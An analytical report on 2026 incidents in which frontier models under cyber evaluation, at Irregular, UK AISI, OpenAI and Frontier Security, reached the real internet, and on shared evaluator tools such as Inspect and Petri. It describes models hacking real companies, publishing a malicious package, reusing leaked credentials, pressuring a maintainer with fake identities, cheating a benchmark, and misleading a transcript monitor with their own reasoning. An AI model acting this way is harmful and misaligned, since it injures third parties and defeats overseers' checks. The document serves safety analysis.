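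The condition about equal quality matters because a developer might pair a strong evaluation method with a very different but much weaker one that also misses most of what the strong one misses. Two independent teams using the strong method could then do better. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that a majority vote among three versions can be worse with different methods than with one method, even if the methods are equally reliable.

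Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus deliberately used different software in the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separation would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Evaluators face a similar trade-off when they compare notes, since a colleague at another organisation may spot a faulty setup but may also pass on an assumption that neither of them has checked. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in joint testing, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike, so that the remaining failures are more likely to be shared.

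## The Irregular setup error that reached four developers

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests in Irregular's environments. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Investors valued the firm at $450 million in 2025, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

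All four developers relied on the same evaluator, but it is less clear how much the individual break-ins had in common. Irregular has described them as a single issue, whereas Anthropic describes several scenarios and several ways out of the test in its own cases.

### Two mistakes in the setup

Testing before a release typically takes at least thousands of simulations with several models, and Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete them, according to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's main public account of the case. The runs that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises.

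The first mistake was an open internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the test machines could reach the internet, and Anthropic says that neither company knew. OpenAI (2026) also reported that its test environment was misconfigured and online, although the prompt described the test as offline.

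The second mistake affected one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. The firm normally checks such names against existing businesses and websites, but this time it missed a little-known real domain. The model's instructions included both the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. A model could leave the exercise and reach a real company if it went looking for the name instead of keeping to those addresses.

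The name would have been harmless in a sealed environment. Three of Anthropic's four incidents arose in other scenarios, so the open connection was dangerous even without the name.

Anthropic's models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally block misuse, though they still had their safety training. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened.

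### What the models did

Anthropic has published by far the most detail, covering seven runs in four incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the earliest, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it explored its surroundings, got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

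Four runs with a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, went wrong because of the matching name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the simulated target before it found the real company. It then downloaded user records and changed some of them. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact among the incidents it had found.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's database.

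In the fourth incident, an internal research model's target machine automatically shut down after 24 hours, in the middle of the task. The model searched for the target, attacked unrelated systems nearby and got into one of them. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

The other developers have published less. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional company shared a real company's name. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) added that it reportedly retrieved no information. OpenAI's model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Meta's case dates from early July.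 EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reported that a prerelease version of Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information on a website and changed the site's database.

Several of these models probably attacked the same company. Irregular wrote that different models had targeted the real domain and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. During its attack, Opus 4.7 also found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there. Adding up the developers' figures would therefore count some victims twice, and Irregular has not given a total.

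### How one developer's search exposed the fault for the others

The open connection was found through a search of Anthropic's records, not an inspection of Irregular's network. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its own records on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by July 24 had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

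| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changes a real website's database |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews its tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic informs Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular informs OpenAI |
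| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August 4 | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| August 5 | Meta confirms its incident |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its account |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents |
| November 3 | Irregular's chief executive comments on the cause |

OpenAI thus learned of its own incident because a competitor had reacted to OpenAI's earlier disclosure. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google found out at the end of July, about two months after the event. Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations it had identified, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

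After Anthropic spoke to Irregular, the news reached other affected developers within days, which is an advantage of sharing an evaluator. If each developer had hired a different firm and all the firms had made the same mistake, Anthropic's discovery would have helped the others only after Anthropic published it, and only if they then searched their own records.

The public learned much more slowly. In early August, when only three developers had come forward, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that a spokesperson for Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. Google did not think its incidents required public disclosure and confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. In its mid-August account, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments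 from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Irregular presumably knew about the fourth case by then, since it later told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

Anthropic's first count was also too low. To publish quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to search for runs with internet access, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from model training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

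Using Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour is an obvious weakness, but the search did find all four known cases again. The other developers have described smaller checks. Meta's security team went through more than 10,000 records of its model's activity. In its August statement, OpenAI relied on an investigation by Irregular, the firm that had made the mistake, to establish how far the damage went.

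### What the incidents had in common

Open internet access is the only condition all the known cases share. The table shows whether the fictional target had a real company's name and, where the developers have explained it, how each model got online.

| Model | Way to the internet | Matching name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Same route as the internal research model | None reported |
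| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct connection from its test container | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials found inside the exercise | None reported |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Through the target machines | None reported |
| OpenAI's model | Not explained | Yes |
| Gemini | Not explained | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Not explained | Probably, by Irregular's account |

Anthropic's models got out by at least three routes, so the cause was probably a lack of isolation around the environments as a whole rather than a single wrong setting in one exercise. If so, blocking outgoing traffic at the environments' outer edge would have closed all three routes. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Since removing one cause would have prevented every failure, the case fits the definition of a common-mode failure.

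The early Opus 4.6 got out in January by the same route that the internal research model used later, in a run where that model's reasoning gave the date as June 2026. The route had therefore either stayed open for about five months or closed and reopened. Irregular was running campaigns for several clients throughout the period, but apparently none included a check that would have revealed the fault, so the incidents still count as one common-mode failure despite the months between them.

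The name was a narrower shared cause. It links the Opus 4.7 runs to the incidents at OpenAI and Google, and probably at Meta, because Irregular used the scenario with several clients. If Irregular had invented a new company for each client, the connection would still have been open, but models from rival developers would probably not have attacked the same business.

### Whether this was one incident or several

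In the summary of its August account, Irregular states that the disclosures after July 30 concerned the same underlying issue, which originated in a single evaluation scenario, and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

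Irregular's statement could be accurate only for the later disclosures by OpenAI and Meta, which may both have come from the scenario with the matching name. Anthropic had already reported on July 30 that each of its three incidents arose in a different scenario, and the January incident arose in yet another. Irregular also says the same security issues were behind Google's case, but it mentions only two real sites, one with the matching name and another with a somewhat similar name. That is hard to reconcile with Google's confirmation that Gemini entered three companies' systems.

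Woodward's distinction also matters for estimating the risk, which requires knowing how many failures there were and how many clients each affected. Irregular mentioned only "a handful" of cases and gave no dates. Woodward complained that nothing in the account was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

One of his other objections is weaker. He thought Irregular contradicted itself by claiming there was a single issue while also saying that internet access was related to many different incidents at multiple organisations. Irregular said this shortly after the UK AI Security Institute had reported trouble in its own tests, and was probably including cases like that one.

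### Why the connection was open

The companies' explanations are not fully consistent. In July, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. A source similarly told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes necessary because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it is less realistic. On this account, the network may have been working as Irregular's staff expected, and the prompt was wrong.

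Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, described a more ordinary mistake at a Bloomberg conference on November 3. According to EconoTimes, he said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day. His account places the error in the network setup rather than the prompt, which agrees with Irregular's statement to *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini should not have been able to get online.

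If the prompt was wrong, the developer and evaluator need a written agreement on what each test can reach. If the network was wrong, someone needs to test it before every campaign. The evidence slightly favours a fault on Irregular's side, because OpenAI also understood that its tests were offline, and a private misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular would not explain that. Either Irregular gave more than one client the same wrong description, or it built the same wrong network for them.

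Anthropic ran these evaluations itself in environments that Irregular had built, and its prompt told Claude that it was offline. This division of work may have let each company assume that the other had checked. Anthropic conceded that either company could have tested every path to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the runs or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. It said it would treat the repairs as if they were its own responsibility.

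Irregular's phrase "human oversight" refers to the name, not the connection. Woodward counted three explanations for the name in the firm's account: staff made a mistake, the real domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after a scenario is finished. He argued that only one could be the actual cause. The first two seem compatible, since a careless search is most likely to miss an obscure domain. But he is right that the third matters. Irregular promises to keep rechecking its fictional names, which directly addresses only domains that became relevant later, and it has not said whether this domain did.

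Lahav also cited time pressure. A deadline of two or three days could easily lead staff to skip a check, but it does not explain why the fault survived from January to July, when Irregular could have used the time between campaigns to test the isolation. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline was a matter of "basic control measures". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also quoted Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another evaluator that could face similar problems. He was more sympathetic and suggested that existing best practices may no longer be enough.

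### Why nobody noticed for six months

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It adds that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so an alarm that reacts to suspicious behaviour would go off constantly. Anthropic's first review reports a similar rate of six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But that total covers all runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, so the rate in the affected exercises alone may have been higher.

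A rate this low still produces incidents when an evaluator runs thousands of simulations for each client. If the chance per run is 1 in 20,000, half of Irregular's upper limit, and runs are independent, a campaign of 5,000 runs has a 22% chance of at least one incident, and ten such campaigns have a 92% chance. The runs were not really independent, since four of Anthropic's seven were repeats of one exercise that found the same company. The calculation still shows why an evaluator with several large clients should have expected an incident eventually.

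The low rate also describes how often models did harm, not how often they could get online. An open connection doesn't depend on chance the way a model's decision to attack a stranger does, so someone could have found it by trying to load a web page from each machine in the exercise. There was also time to react during the runs, which in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the real internet by about its 30th action and did not publish its package until around the 1,400th. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* cited experts who thought monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the experiment.

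A second safeguard might have failed for the same reason as the model. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, another Claude model that reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to the same false conclusion that the environment was a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment during a run, reliably caught the behaviour.

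### How far the models were to blame

On July 30, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a model's failure to act as its developers intend. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was offline, and for most of each run it treated the real systems in its reasoning as part of the exercise. By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote, and it now identified two faults in their behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

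The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed the responses that the model had received from outside systems during its run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real 88% of the time, compared with about 11% without the added evidence, but it went outside the test environment about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet.

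Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable. When the researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model acted against the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

These results support Anthropic's suggestion that a clearer statement of which systems were in scope might have prevented some of the harm. However, in tests with Mythos 5, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the most recent text in the model's context, but only 40% of the time when three more turns followed. An instruction at the start of a run with nearly 2,000 actions might have had little effect by the end.

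Woodward and his colleague Andrew Rogoyski thought Anthropic's statement was more candid than most but objected to its vocabulary. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, they argued that calling a model "willing" to do harm uses "the language of intent" and can mislead people. Their objection applies to some of Anthropic's interpretations, including its attempts to infer hidden doubts from the models' internal activity, which Anthropic considers weak evidence. It does not affect the replay experiments much, because those measure how often a model acts under different conditions.

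Anthropic also found that training may have contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that lacked some exercises meant to teach the model to accept legitimate limits. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a simulation built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The program running the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are more useful for comparing the models than for estimating how often they act this way in ordinary use.

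It is encouraging that Gemini stopped, but three cases show little about how reliably it would do so again. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped on its own. When Anthropic replayed that run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Both models had entered somebody's system before they stopped.

The setup explains why four developers had the same kind of incident within about half a year. The models' behaviour helps explain why some runs did more damage than others. That behaviour may also have been partly shared, since models from all four companies went after real targets under similar conditions. Irregular argues that the domain was so poorly protected that most frontier models would have found it easy to exploit, so the incident reveals little about any particular model. This is a fair point about the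 models' hacking ability, but it doesn't address their judgement. Anthropic later ran experiments to test its models' judgement, and the other developers have not published comparable experiments on their own models.

### Repairs and unfinished investigations

By August 7, Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's source. Omer Nevo, its co-founder and chief technology officer, admitted in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that there was more work to do with the developers on tools to prevent damage. The firm also promised more manual review of what models do and a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

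Cutting the internet connection protected all of Irregular's clients at once. But if Irregular is right that realistic tests sometimes need the internet, its offline tests may have underestimated what a real attacker could do with each client's models. Nobody has published a comparison that would show how large this effect was. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with Irregular.

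Outside readers' best hopes for a fuller account are METR's investigation and a white paper on safe cyber testing that Irregular promised in August. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows an initial eight weeks of work, with an optional extension. It covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR can therefore check Anthropic's account closely, but the published terms don't mention access to the records of Irregular or its other clients. The white paper still had no publication date when Lahav spoke in November, and neither it nor METR's findings appear to have come out by early December.

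## Similar incidents at other test sites: shared cause or separate mistakes

Between July 21 and August 7, 2026, OpenAI, UK AISI and Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity startup, each reported that models under test had used the internet in ways the testers had not planned. News coverage often listed these events with the Irregular case. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, mentions a website called Felony Bench that keeps a running tally by developer.

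Counting the incidents by developer doesn't show whether they had a common cause. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had grouped together incidents caused by different failures. The incidents belong together only if a single repair would have prevented them all.

### UK AISI: internet access by design

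On July 25, AISI began comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises, by running seven models through them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in ten of those runs, that went beyond the limits of the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

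AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. At Irregular, by contrast, the prompt told the models they were offline.

AISI's control of that access failed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they had to leave alone, but it did not explain what they could do on the open internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some prompts also mistakenly put a network needed for the intended solution off limits, which made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI doubts that this mistake accounts for everything, because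 agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too. AISI also had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI said the gap in the instructions arose partly because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such limits spelled out. That explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's own results. On July 21, four days before the evaluation began, it had announced that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported. AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal, and GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted it in 12.6% of runs. AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with earlier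 models.

In this evaluation, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the same open connection and the same gap in their instructions, and blocking the connection would have prevented all 19 actions. This was a small common-mode failure, because one evaluator's design affected two developers. But it was separate from the failure at Irregular, since sealing Irregular's network would have changed nothing at AISI.

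The damage was spread much less evenly than the exposure. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. The simple beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause affects either everyone or nobody, so it would describe these results poorly.

### A direct link between two developers' models

Some of the agents at AISI also affected each other. One left public messages on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

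This part of the incident was a cascade, since one agent's failure contributed to the next. The cascade probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's involvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's second action exposed a server in the test environment to the public internet, and according to OpenAI's description, that action did not depend on the borrowed credential.

Such a link can arise whenever an evaluator gives several clients' models the same challenge and lets them all write to the same public places. It could also distort measurements, because an agent that starts with an earlier agent's accounts and notes isn't taking the same test. A developer's score might then depend on whose model ran first. For the same reason, the runs at AISI were not fully independent, and the rates for each model are only rough estimates.

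AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In August it said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, but as of late October that review had not yet happened. Anthropic has examined the transcripts of its own model's runs, but outsiders still depend mostly on AISI for information about the test's design and how AISI managed it.

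### OpenAI and Hugging Face: no outside evaluator

OpenAI itself ran the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, using a benchmark of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an intermediary program, made by another company, that ran inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in this program and used it to move through the research systems until they got online. They then broke into Hugging Face to take the solutions to the test.

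The OpenAI and Irregular incidents had the same type of consequence but little else in common. The OpenAI incident involved only that developer's models, and no external evaluator built or ran the environment. The two incidents would also have needed different repairs. Loading a web page from each test machine would have exposed the fault at Irregular, but it would probably have found nothing at OpenAI, where the models had to break through a working barrier first.

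The flaw could still have caused a common-mode failure if other test sites had relied on the same intermediary program to keep models offline, since it might have let models out there too. OpenAI reported the flaw to the program's maker. The accounts of the other incidents do not mention it.

### Kimi K3: a shared tool or a local setting

Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on defensive security tasks. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the solution. It attacked nobody, but the score was useless as a measure of its skill.

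Frontier ran the K3 test alone, using Inspect, testing software that AISI gives away, but early coverage made the incident look like a second failure at AISI. Insurance Journal (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, wrote that K3 had got out of a sandbox, or sealed test environment, "from the UK government's AI Security Institute". AISI said that the tool had no inherent vulnerability and that the trouble came from how Frontier had configured it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier had expected the environment to prevent outside access.

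The technical details support AISI's account, though AISI has an obvious interest in clearing its own software. Paganini, who quotes Frontier's findings, traces the leak to an allowlist, which someone has to write, of sites that a test machine may contact. The list was there to let the machine fetch software packages, but it also included GitHub. Most of the web stayed blocked. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, adds that the container settings Inspect generates automatically restrict internet access unless the user overrides them. That article appears to be machine-written and deserves little weight alone, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

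The fault most likely lay in the local configuration, but it is unclear who wrote the allowlist. If Frontier did, the error was Frontier's alone, but if the list came with the benchmark's files, every tester who used them unchanged would have had the same leak, a common-mode failure that nobody had noticed. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) relays Frontier's warning that similar leaks may be contaminating results across the industry. Somebody would have to compare other testers' network settings to confirm that.

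Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also took the episode as a sign that K3 lacks the internal guardrails its rivals have. That comparison is not very convincing, because the American models in Irregular's tests did far more than look up answers.

### Sorting the events

| Event | Internet access | What failed | Developers affected | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Developers believed it was off | Nobody isolated the network or checked it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | One shared error |
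| UK AISI | Deliberately on | Limits on its use, live monitoring | Anthropic, OpenAI | One shared error, unrelated to Irregular's |
| Kimi K3, tested by Frontier Security | Supposed to be off | The allowlist included GitHub | Moonshot | Irregular's kind of error, made separately |
| Hugging Face, tested by OpenAI | No direct access | Unknown flaw in another company's software | OpenAI | Unrelated error |

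The Xbow case belongs with Kimi K3. Xbow's AI agents look for security holes in clients' systems with their permission. During a lab test, the company forgot to switch on its guardrails, and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials. As at Irregular and Frontier, staff evidently assumed that a protection was in place. Xbow disclosed the incident on July 22, about seven months after it happened, and Irregular's earliest known incident dates from January. The disclosures therefore came much closer together than the mistakes, partly because each announcement gave other organisations a reason to search their records or speak up.

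Some of the sites had models in common. Mythos 5 was in both the Irregular and the AISI incidents, and GPT-5.6 Sol was in both the AISI and the Hugging Face incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the AISI evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other developers' models showed similar results. Based on the incidents themselves, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that behaviour this widespread was unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

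If so, test sites that rely on a model's restraint all become less safe at about the same time, when a new generation of models arrives. Newer models did behave better in the follow-up studies. Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models had recognised they were being tested. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which would remove the reliance on restraint.

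### Shared habits and the count of independent evaluators

Martin did say that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." This is a little too strong, because security staff at AISI, OpenAI and Hugging Face all noticed unusual activity. But nobody was watching closely enough to stop the models before they reached outside systems.

Even so, running tests without monitoring was a shared habit that led several organisations to make separate mistakes, rather than a single shared error. A monitor at AISI would not have protected Irregular's clients. Trusting a written statement that a test is offline, as Anthropic did with Irregular's tests, is another such habit.

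To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a new test network has a 10% chance of an unintended opening and that checking it beforehand would find nine out of ten openings. An evaluator that checks would then run an exposed test 1% of the time, while one that relies on the paperwork would do so 10% of the time.

| Arrangement of two evaluators | Chance that both run exposed tests |
|---|---|
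| Separate networks, both check | 0.01% |
| Separate networks, neither checks | 1% |
| One shared network, nobody checks | 10% |

The shared habit of skipping checks makes a double failure a hundred times as likely as it would be with checks, but still only a tenth as likely as with a shared network. Its larger effect is to make scattered incidents more likely. Among five evaluators with separate networks, the chance that at least one runs an exposed test is 4.9% if all of them check and 41% if none do. If the habit was common in the field, we would expect about what happened, with several unconnected sites reporting trouble in one summer.

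An incident at one evaluator is then a warning about the others, even if they share no equipment. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that all evaluators check and that none do. The chance that a given evaluator's next test is exposed is 5.5% before any incident and 9.2% after an exposed test at a different evaluator, because the incident makes it more likely that nobody is checking. Each site also has to make its own repair, whereas Irregular could protect all its clients by cutting a single connection.

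The number of independent evaluators a developer has therefore depends on the fault in question. Two organisations with separate networks count as two if the fault is a wrong setting in one of them. If neither tests whether its network matches its description, they provide no check on that. If the second reviews the first one's results and accepts its statement that the runs were offline, its approval adds no evidence that they were. It makes more sense to count the evaluators that did something that could have revealed the fault, such as trying to reach the internet from inside the test.

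The same mistake at several sites can also bias their scores in the same direction. If several evaluators wrongly believe their tests are offline and use a benchmark whose solutions are public, a capable model can look up the same answers at each site. Their results would agree but overstate the model's skill.

The investigations also have METR in common. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic has an agreement with METR covering the Irregular cases, and AISI chose METR for its own review. METR is therefore better placed than anyone to notice a habit common to all three, though it might miss the habit if it shares it.

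## Shared tools, AI judges and access limits behind separate evaluators

When a model breaks into a real company during a test, people outside the test may notice. The company has logs of the intrusion, and a registry hosting a malicious package can find and remove it. A measurement error leaves no such trace. The test runs to the end, the harness records a plausible score, and no outsider is harmed. Irregular's open connection lasted about six months even though models left traces in other people's systems, so a broken scoring script could last much longer.

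A measurement error can make a model look more dangerous than it is (a false alarm) or less dangerous (a false reassurance). A false alarm may delay a release by weeks, which gives the developer a strong motive to find the mistake. The developer has less reason to recheck a reassuring result, because it doesn't delay the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false alarms and false reassurances are equally common at first, that people recheck 90% of alarming results but only 10% of reassuring ones, and that a recheck always finds the error. Then 90% of the remaining errors are false reassurances. They are also worse for a release decision, because the developer may leave out safeguards that the model needs, and it can't take back a model whose weights it has published.

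Many faults tend to make a model look safer than it is. If a task crashes or the grader never runs, the harness usually records a failure, which in a test of dangerous abilities suggests that the model lacks the ability. Cheating has the opposite effect. Kimi K3, for example, looked up the solution, so its score overstated its skill.

### Inspect and Petri

Evaluators share faults most directly when they run the same software. This is most likely to happen with Inspect, the harness that UK AISI released for free in May 2024. AISI uses it for many of its own evaluations and reports that other government institutions have adopted it. METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, and a member of its technical staff called the tool "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it was dropping its in-house harness and would build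 all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR and Apollo, which both look for misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, therefore rely on the same harness.

Apollo tried Inspect for three months before deciding whether to adopt it. It expected to save effort and to exchange tests with partners more easily, since exchanges had been painful while each team used its own format. The drawbacks it listed were the work of moving old tests, slower addition of new features, a poorer fit to its own needs and less control over the design. It did not list the risk that a fault in Inspect would affect Apollo, METR and AISI at once.

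Sharing a harness may still be the better choice. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and that many users are likely to find bugs that Apollo alone would have missed in its old harness. Suppose a private harness has a 5% chance of an unnoticed scoring fault and the shared one has a 1% chance. A developer that hires one evaluator is better off with the shared harness. But a developer that hires two so that one can catch the other's mistakes is worse off with it, because both results would be wrong 1% of the time, compared with 0.25% with private harnesses.

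The risk of shared mistakes also depends on how much evaluators take from the shared software. Those who write their own tasks and scoring share only the underlying framework. But Inspect also has a companion collection of more than 200 finished tests, and anyone who runs one unchanged adopts any mistakes in its tasks or scoring. AISI has since published an "Engineering Playbook", which explains the rest of its testing infrastructure, including how it isolates test machines, and links to the code where that is public. A new evaluator that follows the playbook will probably make fewer mistakes, but those it does make are more likely to be ones AISI makes too.

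Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, has spread in a similar way. One AI model, the auditor, simulates scenarios for the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* also mentioned that it was used early on in a collaboration with OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect, because it wanted the tool to be independent of any AI developer.

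The transfer helps with a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make two Petri results independent. If Anthropic and AISI both ran Petri on a new Claude model and found little sabotage, the model might be well behaved, or the auditor might be bad at inventing tempting scenarios. Realism is a known weakness, since models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a test. A model that recognised Petri's scenarios and behaved well only there would mislead every user of the tool in the same way. Petri's third version has an add-on that makes tests more realistic by using the model's normal instructions and surrounding software. The third version also lets users change the auditor separately, so two organisations could at least use different auditors.

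### Silent errors on two public leaderboards

The most detailed evidence of how a harness can go wrong unnoticed comes from public leaderboards, not confidential pre-release tests. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results on two leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, from records their maintainers publish. Both measure how well AI agents complete tasks, and both have careful maintainers. HAL runs its agents in a shared harness partly to get rid of common programming mistakes.

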